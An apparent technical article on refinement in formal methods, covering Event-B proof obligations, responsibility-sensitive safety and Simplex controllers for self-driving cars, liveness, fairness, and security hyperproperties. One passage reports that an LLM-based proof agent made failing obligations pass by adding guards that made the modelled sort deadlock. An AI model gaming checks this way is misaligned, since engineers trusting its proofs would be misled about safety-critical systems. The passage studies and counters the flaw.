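- Guard strengthening: I(a) ∧ J(a, s) ∧ H(s, p) ⇒ G(a, p). Whenever the concrete event can occur, so can the abstract one.
- Simulation: I(a) ∧ J(a, s) ∧ H(s, p) ∧ K(s, p, s′) ∧ W ⇒ Q(a, p, a′). Whatever the concrete action does, the abstract action could have done too. W is a witness, a formula in which the engineers give the new value of any abstract variable that the concrete machine no longer contains.

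The concrete event must also preserve J, so that the next step starts from related states. Events with no abstract counterpart must refine "skip", which changes nothing, so they are stuttering steps. Abrial and Hoang (2008) define the full set of obligations in their *Reference Card*, including the requirement that every action have a possible outcome.

The gently braking car from the first section shows how guard strengthening works. Its abstract model let the car drive freely while the remaining distance d was more than v²/8. Suppose the concrete event "cruise" has the guard d > v²/5. Since v²/5 is at least v²/8, the concrete guard implies the abstract one, and the obligation holds. A guard of "false" would satisfy it too, because an event that never occurs cannot violate the abstract model. Engineers who want to exclude deadlock, a state in which no event can occur, have to state its absence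 as a separate theorem.

### A safe distance from the car in front

The proof in the 2024 study also needs assumptions about how others drive, because no car can guarantee by its own efforts that it will never be in a collision. If the vehicles on every side close in on it, it has nowhere to go. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, proposed a set of such assumptions called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS).

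An RSS rule pairs a condition that the car can check at the present moment with a "proper response", a manoeuvre that keeps the car safe if it starts while the condition is true. The assumptions about other drivers come from five informal principles set out in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022). Drivers should not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. They should also take care where they cannot see well, and avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another. Hasuo doesn't expect RSS to end traffic accidents, since other drivers may ignore the principles. In that case, the principles help to settle who was responsible.

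The best-known rule concerns a car that follows another in the same lane. Let the rear car drive at speed v and the front car at vᵢ. The rear car should be able to stop by braking comfortably, at a rate b_min, even if the front car makes an emergency stop at a higher rate b_max. The rear car then needs v²/(2b_min) to stop and the front car needs vᵢ²/(2b_max), so the gap between them must be at least

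max(0, v²/(2b_min) − vᵢ²/(2b_max)).

Suppose a car at 20 m/s is following one at 15 m/s, with b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop and the front car needs 225/16 ≈ 14.1 m, so the gap must be at least 35.9 m.

The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, but it also rules out a collision before they stop. Because the front car brakes harder, the gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car braked harder, the gap could be smallest somewhere in between, and the formula would not check that point.

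The full RSS formula also allows for a response time ρ, during which the rear car might still be accelerating at its maximum rate a_max. The rear car's share of the distance becomes

vρ + ½a_max·ρ² + (v + a_max·ρ)²/(2b_min).

With the sample values that Hasuo quotes, ρ = 0.3 s and a_max = 2 m/s², the required gap in the example rises from 35.9 m to 45.1 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stated the idea in ordinary mathematics, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later proved the same-lane rules collision-free in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

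### An unverified driver and a verified backup

A modern driving system may rely on machine learning to plan its movements, and nobody can write down a model of such a planner that is both accurate and simple enough for a proof. The Simplex architecture avoids the need for one. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller (AC) normally drives. It can be a black box, for instance a neural network.
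- The baseline controller (BC) is a fallback with a simple, verified manoeuvre. It may be slow or uncomfortable.
- The decision module (DM) watches the state of the car and chooses which of the two controllers drives.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the same division of labour for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with the AC responsible for performance and the other parts for safety. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* that the whole system can have a safety proof even though the AC has none. The proof depends only on the BC, the physics of the car, and the limits that the DM places on the AC.

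So most of the difficulty lies in the DM. If it switches too late, the BC takes over when it can no longer keep the car safe, and if it switches too early, the BC does most of the driving. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the design of this switching logic the key challenge of the architecture. Designers usually derive this logic from control theory or by calculating which states the car could reach.

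A Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rule fits the architecture well, because its proper response can serve as the baseline controller and its condition as the basis for the decision module.

### Pulling over

Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, combined RSS, Simplex and Event-B. In their example, a car drives in lane 1 and must stop at a target point on the shoulder (lane 3). One car is ahead of it in lane 1 and two more are in lane 2. A car that only keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front may never leave lane 1 to reach the target.

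Goal-aware RSS, an extension of RSS that Hasuo and others published in 2022, divides the task into four subscenarios. In S1 the car gets ready to merge between the two cars in lane 2. In S2 it changes to lane 2, in S3 it changes to the shoulder, and in S4 it stops at the target. The method works backwards from S4, calculating what must be true at its start for the car to be able to stop at the target. It adds that condition to the goal of S3, and so on back to S1.

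For S4 the starting condition is already familiar:

x_T − x ≥ v²/(2b_min),

where x is the car's position and x_T the target. With b_min = 4 this is the invariant v² ≤ 8d from the first section. We can write φ(x, v) for this condition, which means that a car at x with speed v still has room to stop comfortably.

Goal-aware RSS gives the baseline controller a verified manoeuvre, but it doesn't show that the decision module switches to that controller in time. Kobayashi and colleagues modelled the complete loop, in which the controller repeatedly observes, decides and acts, adding detail over three Event-B machines.

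**The whole controller.** The first machine, M4,0, contains no AC, BC or DM. Its only variables are the position x and the speed v. The invariants require that the car is never past the target, that its speed stays between zero and the legal limit v_max, and that φ(x, v) holds. Apart from initialisation there is a single event, which stands for one cycle of the controller. Measuring time in cycles, we can write it like this:

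```
event run
  any    p_x, p_v
  where  0 ≤ p_x ≤ x_T
         0 ≤ p_v ≤ v_max
         x_T − p_x ≥ p_v² / (2 b_min)
         x ≤ p_x ≤ x + v + a_max/2
         v − b_max ≤ p_v ≤ v + a_max
  then   x, v := p_x, p_v
```

The parameters p_x and p_v are the position and speed at the end of the cycle. The last two lines of the guard restrict them to what is physically possible, since a car at full acceleration for one cycle covers v + a_max/2 and gains a_max in speed. The first three lines repeat the invariants for the new values, so the event trivially preserves them. M4,0 rests on the assumption that some controller will produce suitable values, and the later machines must specify how.

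The second machine, M4,1, adds one variable that records which controller is driving and another that records the car's speed when the BC last took over. It splits "run" into four events: AC→AC, AC→BC, BC→BC and BC→AC. Each event name gives the controller driving in the current cycle, followed by the one that will drive in the next.

In the third machine, M4,2, the BC cruises at constant speed and then brakes at b_min until it stops on the target.

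### How a proof produced the switching condition

In M4,1 the AC's events cannot keep the third line of the guard of "run", because there is no way to look inside the AC and check that it will leave room to stop. Guard strengthening therefore requires a proof that it always does. Kobayashi and colleagues made this possible with a new invariant, which they call "switching". If the AC is driving, then φ would still hold after one cycle of full acceleration:

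φ(x + v + a_max/2, v + a_max).

Full acceleration is the worst action the AC can take. If the car has room to stop after accelerating fully, it also has room after any other action, which would leave it farther away and moving more slowly. So φ holds at the end of the cycle whatever the AC does, and the guard-strengthening obligation follows.

But each event that leaves the AC in charge must preserve the new invariant too. After such an event the car may already be at x + v + a_max/2 with speed v + a_max, and "switching" then requires that it could accelerate for one more cycle and still have room. The old invariant covers only the first of these cycles, so this obligation cannot be proved from it. The missing hypothesis is that φ holds after two cycles of full acceleration:

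φ(x + 2v + 2a_max, v + 2a_max).

Kobayashi and colleagues report that they found the switching condition while trying to discharge the obligation. They made it a guard of BC→AC and AC→AC, and its negation a guard of AC→BC. Once the condition fails, the AC finishes the current cycle and the BC takes over.

The DM looks two cycles ahead because its decision takes effect only when the current cycle ends. Suppose a cycle lasts half a second, a_max is 2 m/s² and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. After one cycle of full acceleration, the car would have covered 10.25 m and reached 21 m/s, from which it needs 55.1 m to stop comfortably. A DM that looked only one cycle ahead would therefore let the AC continue at any distance above 65.4 m. If it did so at 70 m, the car could be 59.75 m from the target and travelling at 21 m/s half a second later. The DM would then detect the danger, but the AC would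 remain in control for another cycle. By the end of it, the car could be travelling at 22 m/s with 49 m left, when it would need 60.5 m to stop comfortably. Looking two cycles ahead gives a sufficient threshold of 21 + 60.5 = 81.5 m.

The full RSS formula accounts for response time in the same way, with ρ here equal to two cycles. The Event-B model uses the simpler distance formula without ρ, and the proof adds the delay back. A faster computer with cycles of a tenth of a second would reduce the threshold to 56.1 m.

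The guard is stricter than necessary for BC→AC because it allows for two cycles of acceleration, although the BC drives during the first and never accelerates. With half-second cycles, a cruising BC could safely hand back control at 75.4 m instead of 81.5 m, so the stricter guard reduces performance somewhat without compromising safety.

### Checking the fallback manoeuvre

M4,2 must now show that the BC's manoeuvre meets the demands of the earlier machines. When the BC takes over at speed v with distance d remaining, it calculates two times:

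- cruising time = d/v − v/(2b_min)
- braking time = v/b_min

At 20 m/s and 80 m from the target, the car cruises for 1.5 seconds, covering 30 m, and then brakes for 5 seconds, covering the remaining 50 m. φ holds exactly when the cruising time is zero or more. If the DM switched too late, the formula would give a negative cruising time.

In M4,2, the events in which the BC drives no longer contain the guards on p_x and p_v. For example, the event in which the BC cruises and then hands back to the AC sets p_x = x + v and p_v = v, and requires at least one cycle of cruising time to remain. The engineers must prove that these guards imply the ones they removed. To show that the car will still have room to stop, the proof uses the invariant that the remaining distance equals the planned cruising distance plus the braking distance. With t cycles of cruising left, the remaining distance is d =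 vt + v²/(2b_min). After one cycle, it is v(t − 1) + v²/(2b_min), which is at least v²/(2b_min) because t ≥ 1.

The guards on the AC→BC event still require the new speed to be at most v_max and the acceleration to stay within the physical limit a_max. The engineers can prove that the BC's manoeuvre stays within such limits, but nobody checks that the AC does, so the guards on the AC's events are assumptions. If the real AC broke the speed limit, the proof would not apply. To remove that assumption, the designers would need a speed limiter outside the AC, or a DM that also checks for speeding.

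### Changing lanes

In S3, the car changes from lane 2 to the shoulder with another car ahead of it. Kobayashi and colleagues again used three machines, but wrote new ones. M3,0 adds the position and speed of the leading car, and a clock for the lane change, which they assume takes a fixed time. The limit on the clock replaces the invariant that the car is never past the target. The car must still have room to stop at the target, and must now keep the RSS distance from the leading car. The starting condition for S3 also requires the car to go no faster than the leading car. If both drive at 15 m/s, the RSS distance is 14.1 m.

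In M3,1, the DM's look-ahead covers both distances. In M3,2, the BC's times change because the car should not stop in the middle of a lane change. It only has to be slow enough at the end to begin S4. The car cruises for as long as it could in S4, then brakes for the rest of the lane change. For example, at 15 m/s, 60 m from the target and with 4 seconds of the lane change left, it cruises for about 2.1 seconds and brakes for about 1.9. It then enters S4 at 7.5 m/s with 7.0 m to go, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

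The BC provably keeps its distance from the leading car because it never accelerates and the leading car never slows down.

According to the paper, the machines for S2 resemble those for S3, with an additional car to watch. S1 is more complicated because the car has four possible responses, such as speeding up to pass one of the cars in lane 2 or slowing down to match the other. The model represents all four as accelerating, cruising and braking for varying lengths of time, and an added variable records which response the BC chose.

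### What the pull-over proofs leave out

The model assumes that the other cars drive at constant speed. The short proof for S3 and the preconditions that goal-aware RSS calculates both depend on this assumption, but on a real road the leading car may brake at any moment. Eberhart and colleagues handle this in the same pull-over scenario with two layers of Simplex. While the other cars keep their speed, the inner controller follows goal-aware RSS, and they prove that the car both avoids collisions and reaches its target. If one of the other cars changes speed, a second DM switches to the ordinary RSS rule, and they prove only that the car avoids collisions.

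The Event-B model also leaves out perception error, so the DM knows the true positions of the target and the other cars. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a variable for the perceived target and an assumption about how far it can be from the real one. A safety margin would follow from that assumption. In the first section, the same reasoning moved the braking point back by 2 m.

Every proof obligation for the controller had to be discharged by hand. Positions and speeds are real numbers, which Event-B supports only through an extension, and Rodin's automatic provers are weak on models that use it. By contrast, Mammar and colleagues represent a railway track with whole numbers and report that Rodin's provers discharged all their obligations except those about one part of the standard. The failed proofs exposed an ambiguity in the standard's rules for updating the state of a track section.

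### Letting a language model plan the refinement

In the pull-over study, people decided what each machine should contain and which invariants would connect them. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Event-B Agent*, tested whether a large language model could do this work. Their system starts from a list of requirements in English and goes through four stages:

1. The language model divides the requirements among a series of refinement steps. For each step, it also describes in English a gluing invariant that would link the new machine to the previous one.
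2. It writes the machine for the next step in a fixed format. Compilation errors go back to the model until the machine is well formed.
3. A model checker looks for violations of the invariants, including the gluing invariants, within a limited range of states. Rodin's provers then try to discharge the obligations.
4. When a proof fails, a program compares it with seven categories of common failure and suggests repairs. The language model chooses an edit from a fixed library, such as strengthening a guard, adding an invariant or applying a general hypothesis to a particular value.

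In the paper's main example, the requirements describe a search for the smallest value in a list. The abstract machine has an event that picks a position j with the smallest value. The concrete machine examines the list one position at a time, using an index i. The proposed gluing invariant is that, during the search, j holds the position of the smallest value examined so far. A person would write the same invariant, and the refinement proof depends on it.

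The language model cannot introduce a false proof, because the system keeps a repair only if the provers discharge the obligation. The system also replays the earlier proofs after every change to a machine. The language model can still produce correct proofs about a machine that does not match the requirements.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 27 examples, including textbook algorithms and real-world systems, each with 3 to 24 requirements. The resulting models had 182 proof obligations on average. All the methods used GPT-5, released in August 2025. One baseline asked GPT-5 for an Event-B model and ran the automatic provers. Another used the coding assistant Cursor, and a third adapted PAT-Agent, an earlier system that repairs models with a model checker but without proofs. In the table, a method fulfils a requirement if its model contains the requirement and the provers discharge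 every obligation connected with it.

| Method | Obligations discharged | Requirements covered | Requirements fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with automatic provers | 89.2% | 92.5% | 69.0% |
| Cursor | 90.1% | 89.3% | 68.9% |
| PAT-Agent | 95.6% | 92.1% | 75.8% |
| Event-B Agent | 97.9% | 97.1% | 93.8% |

Examples took an average of 74 minutes and 57 calls to the language model. On the nine simplest, a version that wrote a single machine fulfilled 95.8% of requirements and the full system, which used refinement, fulfilled 94.2%. On the nine most complex, the single-machine version fulfilled 75.5% and the full system 93.7%. These results are fairly direct evidence that refinement makes proofs easier, at least for this kind of prover and model.

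The figures for fulfilled requirements depend on properties proved for an abstract machine also holding in the machines that refine it, which is guaranteed only if all the refinement obligations are discharged. The system discharged 92.6% of them overall and 82.1% in the complex examples. Even one open obligation means that the proofs about the abstract machine do not yet apply to the concrete one, so for a safety-critical system an engineer would still have to complete the refinement proof.

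A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), found a more serious weakness. The team ran Event-B Agent on the same 27 examples with a smaller language model, GPT-5.4 mini. It again fulfilled the most requirements, with a score of 0.941. But when the team compared the generated models' behaviour with traces from correct reference models, Event-B Agent scored 0.487, below the 0.629 of a basic agent that did not use proofs.

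The cause was often a guard that was too strong. In a model of selection sort, the event that moves the smallest remaining value to the front failed a proof obligation. Event-B Agent repaired it by adding guards that, in effect, required the value to be at the front already. The proof then succeeded, but the algorithm deadlocked on any unsorted list. In the pull-over model, a guard that let the AC drive only while the car was standing still would also discharge the safety obligations.

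The team's new system, ProGS, makes this kind of repair harder. It arranges the events as the leaves of a tree whose branching points each divide a situation into cases, and it checks that each set of cases covers the whole situation. If a repair strengthens one event's guard, another event has to handle the states that the guard now excludes. ProGS scored 0.697 on matching the reference traces and 0.903 on fulfilled requirements. Without the structural checks, which include the coverage check, it scored 0.600 on matching the traces and 0.962 on fulfilled requirements.

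## Liveness and other properties that refinement can lose

The selection sort that deadlocked on every unsorted list passed its proofs because Event-B's obligations about guards, actions and invariants concern only events that occur. Forward simulation has the same gap. A model that never takes a step has no steps to match, so under the step conditions it counts as a refinement of any model with a corresponding initial state.

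The first section's proof that refinement preserves liveness remains valid because it compares complete behaviours. If the abstract model rules out halting, a model that does nothing is not a refinement of it, but can still satisfy the step conditions. Forward simulation alone does not preserve liveness, so *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) adds a progress condition.

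### A car parked short of its target

The pull-over model from the previous section shows how little the standard obligations demand. Suppose the car has stopped 30 m short of the target, so x = x_T − 30 and v = 0. In the first machine, the event "run" may choose p_x = x and p_v = 0, which means that the car stands still for one cycle. All the guards hold:

- 0 ≤ p_x ≤ x_T, because the car has not passed the target.
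- 0 ≤ p_v ≤ v_max, because the speed is zero.
- x_T − p_x ≥ p_v²/(2b_min), because 30 ≥ 0.
- x ≤ p_x ≤ x + v + a_max/2, because the car has not moved.
- v − b_max ≤ p_v ≤ v + a_max, because −b_max ≤ 0 ≤ a_max.

The event leaves the state unchanged, so it can repeat forever. The car never reaches its target, and no invariant fails.

The second machine allows this too. With half-second cycles and a_max = 2 m/s², a standing car that accelerated fully for two cycles would travel 1 m, reach 2 m/s and need another 0.5 m to stop. The decision module therefore leaves the advanced controller in charge of any car standing at least 1.5 m short of the target, even if that controller never moves it. Switching to the baseline controller would not move the car either, because that controller only cruises at the current speed or brakes. Kobayashi and colleagues describe their switching invariant as keeping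 the car "goal-achieving and safe". This is true while the car is moving, because the baseline controller can then bring it to the target, but no obligation prevents the advanced controller from stopping the car short of the target.

### Deadlock

*Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (Schneider, Treharne and colleagues, 2014) describes a lift with two events, "top" and "ground". After every trip to the top, the lift eventually returns to the ground. A refinement adds the events "openDoors" and "closeDoors" and lets the lift move only while its doors are closed. This refinement meets the standard obligations, but the lift may now stay at the top forever.

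One reason is deadlock. If the guard of "closeDoors" is too strong, the doors may be open with no event possible. To exclude this, engineers can prove relative deadlock freedom, which means that whenever some abstract event is possible, some concrete event is possible too. With G₁ to Gₙ for the abstract guards, H₁ to Hₘ for the concrete ones, and I and J for the invariant and gluing invariant as before:

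I ∧ J ∧ (G₁ ∨ … ∨ Gₙ) ⇒ H₁ ∨ … ∨ Hₘ

(For an event with parameters, the guard here means that suitable parameter values exist.)

When the lift is at the top with its doors open, the abstract event "ground" is possible. The obligation then requires "closeDoors" to be possible, because no other concrete event is.

Hudon, Hoang and Ostroff point out in *The Unit-B Method* (2020) that this formula grows with the number of events and that engineers cannot, in general, break its proof into smaller ones. The formula is also a weak requirement, since the parked car satisfies it simply because "run" is always possible.

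### Divergence and variants

Even if "closeDoors" is always possible, the doors could open and close forever without the lift moving. Each of these events is a stuttering step at the abstract level, and an endless run of such steps is called a divergence.

To rule it out, engineers choose a variant V, usually an expression whose value is a natural number, and mark the new events as convergent. Every convergent event must then make V smaller:

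I ∧ J ∧ H ∧ K ⇒ V(s′) < V(s)

Here H is the event's guard and K is its action, which takes the machine from state s to s′. A natural number cannot decrease forever, so convergent events cannot go on forever without some other event occurring.

Hudon and colleagues give a variant for processes that compete for a shared resource. The same model fits three driverless shuttles with a single charging bay. Each shuttle is working, waiting or charging. "Request" takes a shuttle from working to waiting, "enter" takes it from waiting to charging if the bay is free, and "exit" takes it back to work. We want to show that "enter" keeps happening, so we make the other two events convergent, with the variant

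V = 2 × (number charging) + (number working).

Suppose one shuttle is charging, the other two are working, and "enter" does not occur:

| Event | Charging | Working | Waiting | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| exit | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| request | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| request | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| request | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

After four events, only "enter" is possible. It raises V to 2, which is allowed because "enter" is not convergent. The factor of 2 is necessary because "exit" turns a charging shuttle into a working one, which would otherwise leave V unchanged. With three shuttles, V never exceeds 4, so at most four other events can occur before the next "enter". Together with deadlock freedom, this proves that shuttles keep entering the bay.

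Engineers who cannot yet find a variant for an event can mark it as anticipated. An anticipated event must not increase the current variant, and a later refinement must make it convergent. But some events can never become convergent. Pedestrians may keep stepping into the road, for example, and no design decision will produce a variant that this event always decreases. Hudon and colleagues object that Event-B no longer preserves liveness once a refinement needs such a spontaneous event.

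### Fairness and how to refine it

The variant shows that some shuttle always gets to charge, but two shuttles could take turns while the third waits forever. Preventing this requires an assumption about the scheduler, which decides what happens when several events are possible.

Under weak fairness, an event that stays possible eventually occurs. This does not guarantee that the third shuttle ever enters the bay, because its "enter" event becomes impossible every time another shuttle takes the bay. Under strong fairness, an event that becomes possible again and again eventually occurs, so the third shuttle does enter, provided that no shuttle stays in the bay forever.

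A real scheduler has to make the assumption true, so the engineers must refine the assumption along with the rest of the model. For this purpose, Unit-B, a method based on Event-B and an older formalism called UNITY, gives events schedules, each made up of a coarse schedule c and a fine schedule f. If c holds continuously and f becomes true again and again, the event must eventually occur. For the third shuttle, c is "this shuttle is waiting" and f is "the bay is free". An event without a schedule, such as "request", need never occur.

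When a refinement changes an event's schedule from c and f to c′ and f′, the engineers can justify the change by proving four conditions:

- Whenever c and f hold together, c′ holds then or later.
- Once c′ holds, it stays true unless c becomes false.
- Whenever c and f hold together, f′ holds then or later.
- Whenever c′ and f′ hold together, f holds.

These ensure that the new schedule forces the event to occur whenever the old one did. The schedules must also imply the event's guard. Otherwise the model could require an event when its guard forbids it, and no system could implement the model.

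Hudon and colleagues apply these rules to a railway station that every train must eventually leave. In one of their models, a controller turns a platform's signal green. The fine schedule for this event is that the exit track is free and no other platform has a green signal. This condition may repeatedly become true and then false as other trains leave, so a program that checks it at intervals might miss it every time. The next model adds a queue, and only the platform at its head can get a green signal. Once the exit is free for that platform, it stays free until the train there has had its turn, so the event no longer needs a fine schedule and checking at intervals is enough.

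The proof still has to show that every waiting platform reaches the head of the queue. The proof's variant is the number of platforms ahead of it in the queue. Each reduction by one takes up to three steps: a train leaves the exit track, the signal at the head of the queue turns green, and the train there moves out. The queue rules out some useful behaviour, such as a train that is ahead of schedule letting another one pass.

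### Other ways to preserve liveness

The main alternatives to Unit-B differ in what they preserve and in how much work they leave to the engineer.

| Approach | What carries over to later models | What the engineer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-B | All progress properties | Schedules, and proofs of the conditions above when they change |
| Event-B with temporal logic | Temporal properties of events that the earlier machine already has | Variants for new events, and a proof that the final machine cannot deadlock |
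| TLA+ | Everything that the abstract formula implies | Fairness conditions in both models, and a proof that the concrete ones imply the abstract ones |
| CSP with failures-divergences refinement | Absence of deadlock and divergence, and the events on offer | Models small enough for an automatic check |

For Event-B, Schneider and colleagues prove that a property in linear temporal logic still holds after a chain of refinements under three conditions. The final machine must be free of deadlock, no anticipated events may remain in it, and the property must depend only on events that were present when the engineers proved it. The property "closeDoors never occurs" fails the last condition, since it holds for the first lift only because that lift has no doors. Intermediate machines may deadlock or diverge, so they need not satisfy the property. In the paper's vending machine example, customers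 can keep inserting coins forever in two intermediate machines. The final machine limits their credit to the number of items in stock, and with that limit every selection leads to a purchase.

*TREBL* (Schewe, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2025) gives proof rules for a temporal logic based on Event-B and proves that every valid formula has a proof in a sufficiently refined machine, where the necessary variants can be defined. The result shows that these variants exist, as Abadi and Lamport's theorem does for mappings, but finding them can still be difficult.

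In TLA+, Lamport's specification language, liveness is part of the model. A specification has the form

Init ∧ □[Next]_vars ∧ F

where Init describes the initial states, the middle part says that every step either follows Next or leaves the variables unchanged, and F contains the fairness assumptions. Without F, the formula allows behaviours in which nothing happens. One specification refines another if its whole formula implies the other's, so liveness carries over by ordinary logic. The difficulty is in proving the implication.

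*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard TLA+ tools give limited help with liveness, because the model checker TLC handles only small configurations and the prover TLAPS has limited support for liveness. The team translated TLA+ specifications into the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and tested how well 11 language models could write the proofs. Each model attempted ten tasks of each type. Together, the models succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at liveness tasks, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the three types of safety property. But the two strongest, Anthropic's Opus-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol-pro, solved every task. Finding a liveness proof may therefore soon be less of a problem than choosing its assumptions. Some properties needed assumptions that were missing from the specification, and the team reports that it remains hard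 to tell when adding one is justified. They leave refinement from these specifications to code for future work.

Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) describes systems by the events in which they can take part. Its failures-divergences refinement can detect a model that does nothing, because it also compares what models refuse to do. A failure is a pair (σ, X), in which the system has performed the sequence of events σ, has no internal steps left to take, and refuses every event in X. Every failure of the concrete model must be a failure of the abstract one, and the concrete model must not add divergences. Suppose the abstract process performs the event a and then stops. A process that stops at once has the failure (⟨⟩, {a}), meaning it refuses a at the start. The abstract process has no such failure, so the idle process does not refine it, even though the idle process performs only the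 empty sequence of events, which the abstract process allows.

Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor (2025), in *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B*, built an automatic check of this kind. In a model of railway signalling, it found a new event that could repeat forever without changing anything. In a model of a dialysis machine, an event that set the patient's values was always possible, so it too could repeat forever. After they changed the model so that this event could occur only once, the check succeeded in about 4 seconds. The tool can handle only finite models, and the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so larger models may be too large for it to check.

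Their check is stricter than ordinary refinement, which makes it unsuitable for some designs. Under certain conditions, including that each abstract event has a predictable effect, it guarantees that the concrete model can still perform every sequence of events that the abstract one could. This suits a vending machine, where a customer should not lose the option of buying water. But the gently braking car would fail the check, because it does not cruise at some distances where the abstract model allows it. The car's designers had left that choice open to settle later, whereas the check requires every choice in the abstract model to be kept. Keeping events possible also does not guarantee that they occur, so a fairness assumption may still be needed.

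### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Hudon and colleagues note that a program that checks a coarse schedule only once a year still implements the schedule correctly. Similarly, a car that takes a year to pull over satisfies the requirement that it "eventually pulls over". Passengers need the car to pull over by a deadline, and adding one turns the requirement into a safety property.

Suppose the car must be standing at the target within 60 seconds. If a clock τ starts at zero, the invariant is "τ ≤ 60, or the car is standing at the target". The car parked 30 m short violates this invariant as soon as the clock passes 60, so the ordinary proof of invariant preservation would fail and reveal the problem. Once the engineers have proved the invariant, step-by-step refinement preserves it without any fairness assumption. A violation can also be observed during a journey.

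To guarantee a deadline, engineers need an upper limit on the duration of every step, including those that depend on other people. They cannot guarantee that a car will merge within 60 seconds unless they assume that a gap will appear in the traffic. Deadlines also make later refinements harder. For example, if a car must stop within 5.5 seconds of an obstacle appearing, a refinement might allow 0.5 seconds for sensing and 5 for braking. A sensor that takes 0.7 seconds would break that refinement, but not a proof that the car eventually stops.

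To prove a deadline, engineers must also show that the clock can always advance. If no event can take τ past 60, the invariant holds whatever the car does. Kobayashi and colleagues' lane-change machine has such a clock. Its invariant requires the elapsed time to be at most the time allowed, but the machine updates the clock to the smaller of the allowed time and the elapsed time plus one cycle, so the clock cannot exceed its limit. This is harmless in their model, which assumes that the lane change takes exactly the allowed time, but the invariant is no evidence that a real car would finish in time.

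### When the missing behaviours matter

Some requirements can fail even though refinement preserves every safety and liveness property. Suppose a system holds a secret bit h and publishes a bit o. The abstract model A outputs a random bit, which we represent by allowing either value. Writing each behaviour as (h, o), the two models are:

- A: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)
- C: (0, 0), (1, 1)

C outputs the secret. Both of its behaviours are also behaviours of A, so C refines A. But anyone who sees C output 1 knows that the secret is 1. They would learn nothing from seeing A output 1, because A can do so whether the secret is 0 or 1.

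The security requirement is that every behaviour has another with the same output and a different secret. C leaks the secret because it lacks (0, 1) and (1, 0). Neither behaviour of C is wrong in itself, so we can check the requirement only by looking at the whole set of behaviours.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties in a 2010 paper. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of behaviours, and a model M satisfies it if B(M), the set of all M's behaviours, is a member of H. An ordinary property φ corresponds to the hyperproperty whose members are the subsets of φ. Removing behaviours from a subset of φ leaves another subset of φ, so refinement preserves ordinary properties. Refinement can break the requirement on the secret bit by removing behaviours that must exist for the requirement to hold.

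Refinement preserves some other hyperproperties, such as "any two behaviours have the same output". A model that always outputs 0 satisfies this property and refines A, and its output reveals nothing about the secret. The same is true of every refinement of that model. Engineers can therefore protect a secret by removing the choice of output before they refine further, although this rules out designs that need randomness.

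*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) discusses this "refinement paradox" in the B method, but suggests that the name may be an overstatement, since refinement is meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but an engineer who proves that an abstract model keeps a secret still needs a separate argument that the code does. In *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, Kammüller (2024) derives conditions for secure refinement from Carroll Morgan's idea of a "shadow", the set of values for a secret that an observer cannot rule out. The shadow remains {0, 1} when A outputs a bit, but shrinks to a single value when C does.

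Systems that run several programs at once can leak information in further ways. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) gives an example with a stack, a data structure from which programs remove the most recently added item first. A program's secret stays hidden if every stack operation is instantaneous, but if the operations take several steps, a scheduler can time them so that the secret appears in a public variable. This happens even though the second stack refines the first. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) finds that methods designed for sequential programs miss such leaks because they ignore the intermediate steps.

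### Agents that pursue goals

Removing behaviours can also change how a goal-directed system uses those that remain. In *A Refinement Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Li and Smith model an agent as a set of possible actions and a prioritised list of goals. The agent must choose actions that can lead to its current goal. If it cannot reach that goal, it turns to the next one. If it can reach none of its goals, it may do anything its actions allow, which Li and Smith call unmotivated behaviour.

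Adding a goal to the end of the list always gives a refinement, because it only restricts unmotivated behaviour. But if one set of actions refines another, giving both the same goal may destroy the refinement, so restricting behaviour this way is not monotonic.

Li and Smith give the example of an agent that is a car choosing its own route, with the goal that the travel time of its current route never increases. Suppose it is on route R1, which takes 40 minutes, and the navigator then reports that R1 will take 45 minutes and R2 only 35. A car that can choose either route must switch to R2, because staying on R1 would violate the goal. Now suppose a refinement removes the option of taking R2. This is an ordinary refinement of the car's actions, since it only removes a choice. But the refined car cannot meet its goal, so staying on R1, which the goal forbade the original car to do, becomes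 permissible unmotivated behaviour.

The refinement fails for a reason similar to that in the secret bit example. Whether the car may stay on R1 depends on whether another behaviour exists. Designers could easily cause this failure by accident, for instance by adding a safety restriction that blocks the only route to a goal.

Li and Smith therefore propose an extra proof obligation. If the concrete agent has no choice left that could lead to its goal, the abstract agent must also have had none at the corresponding point. The refinement that removes R2 fails this test. A refinement in which the car always chooses the fastest available route passes, because the car can still reach its goal whenever the original car could.

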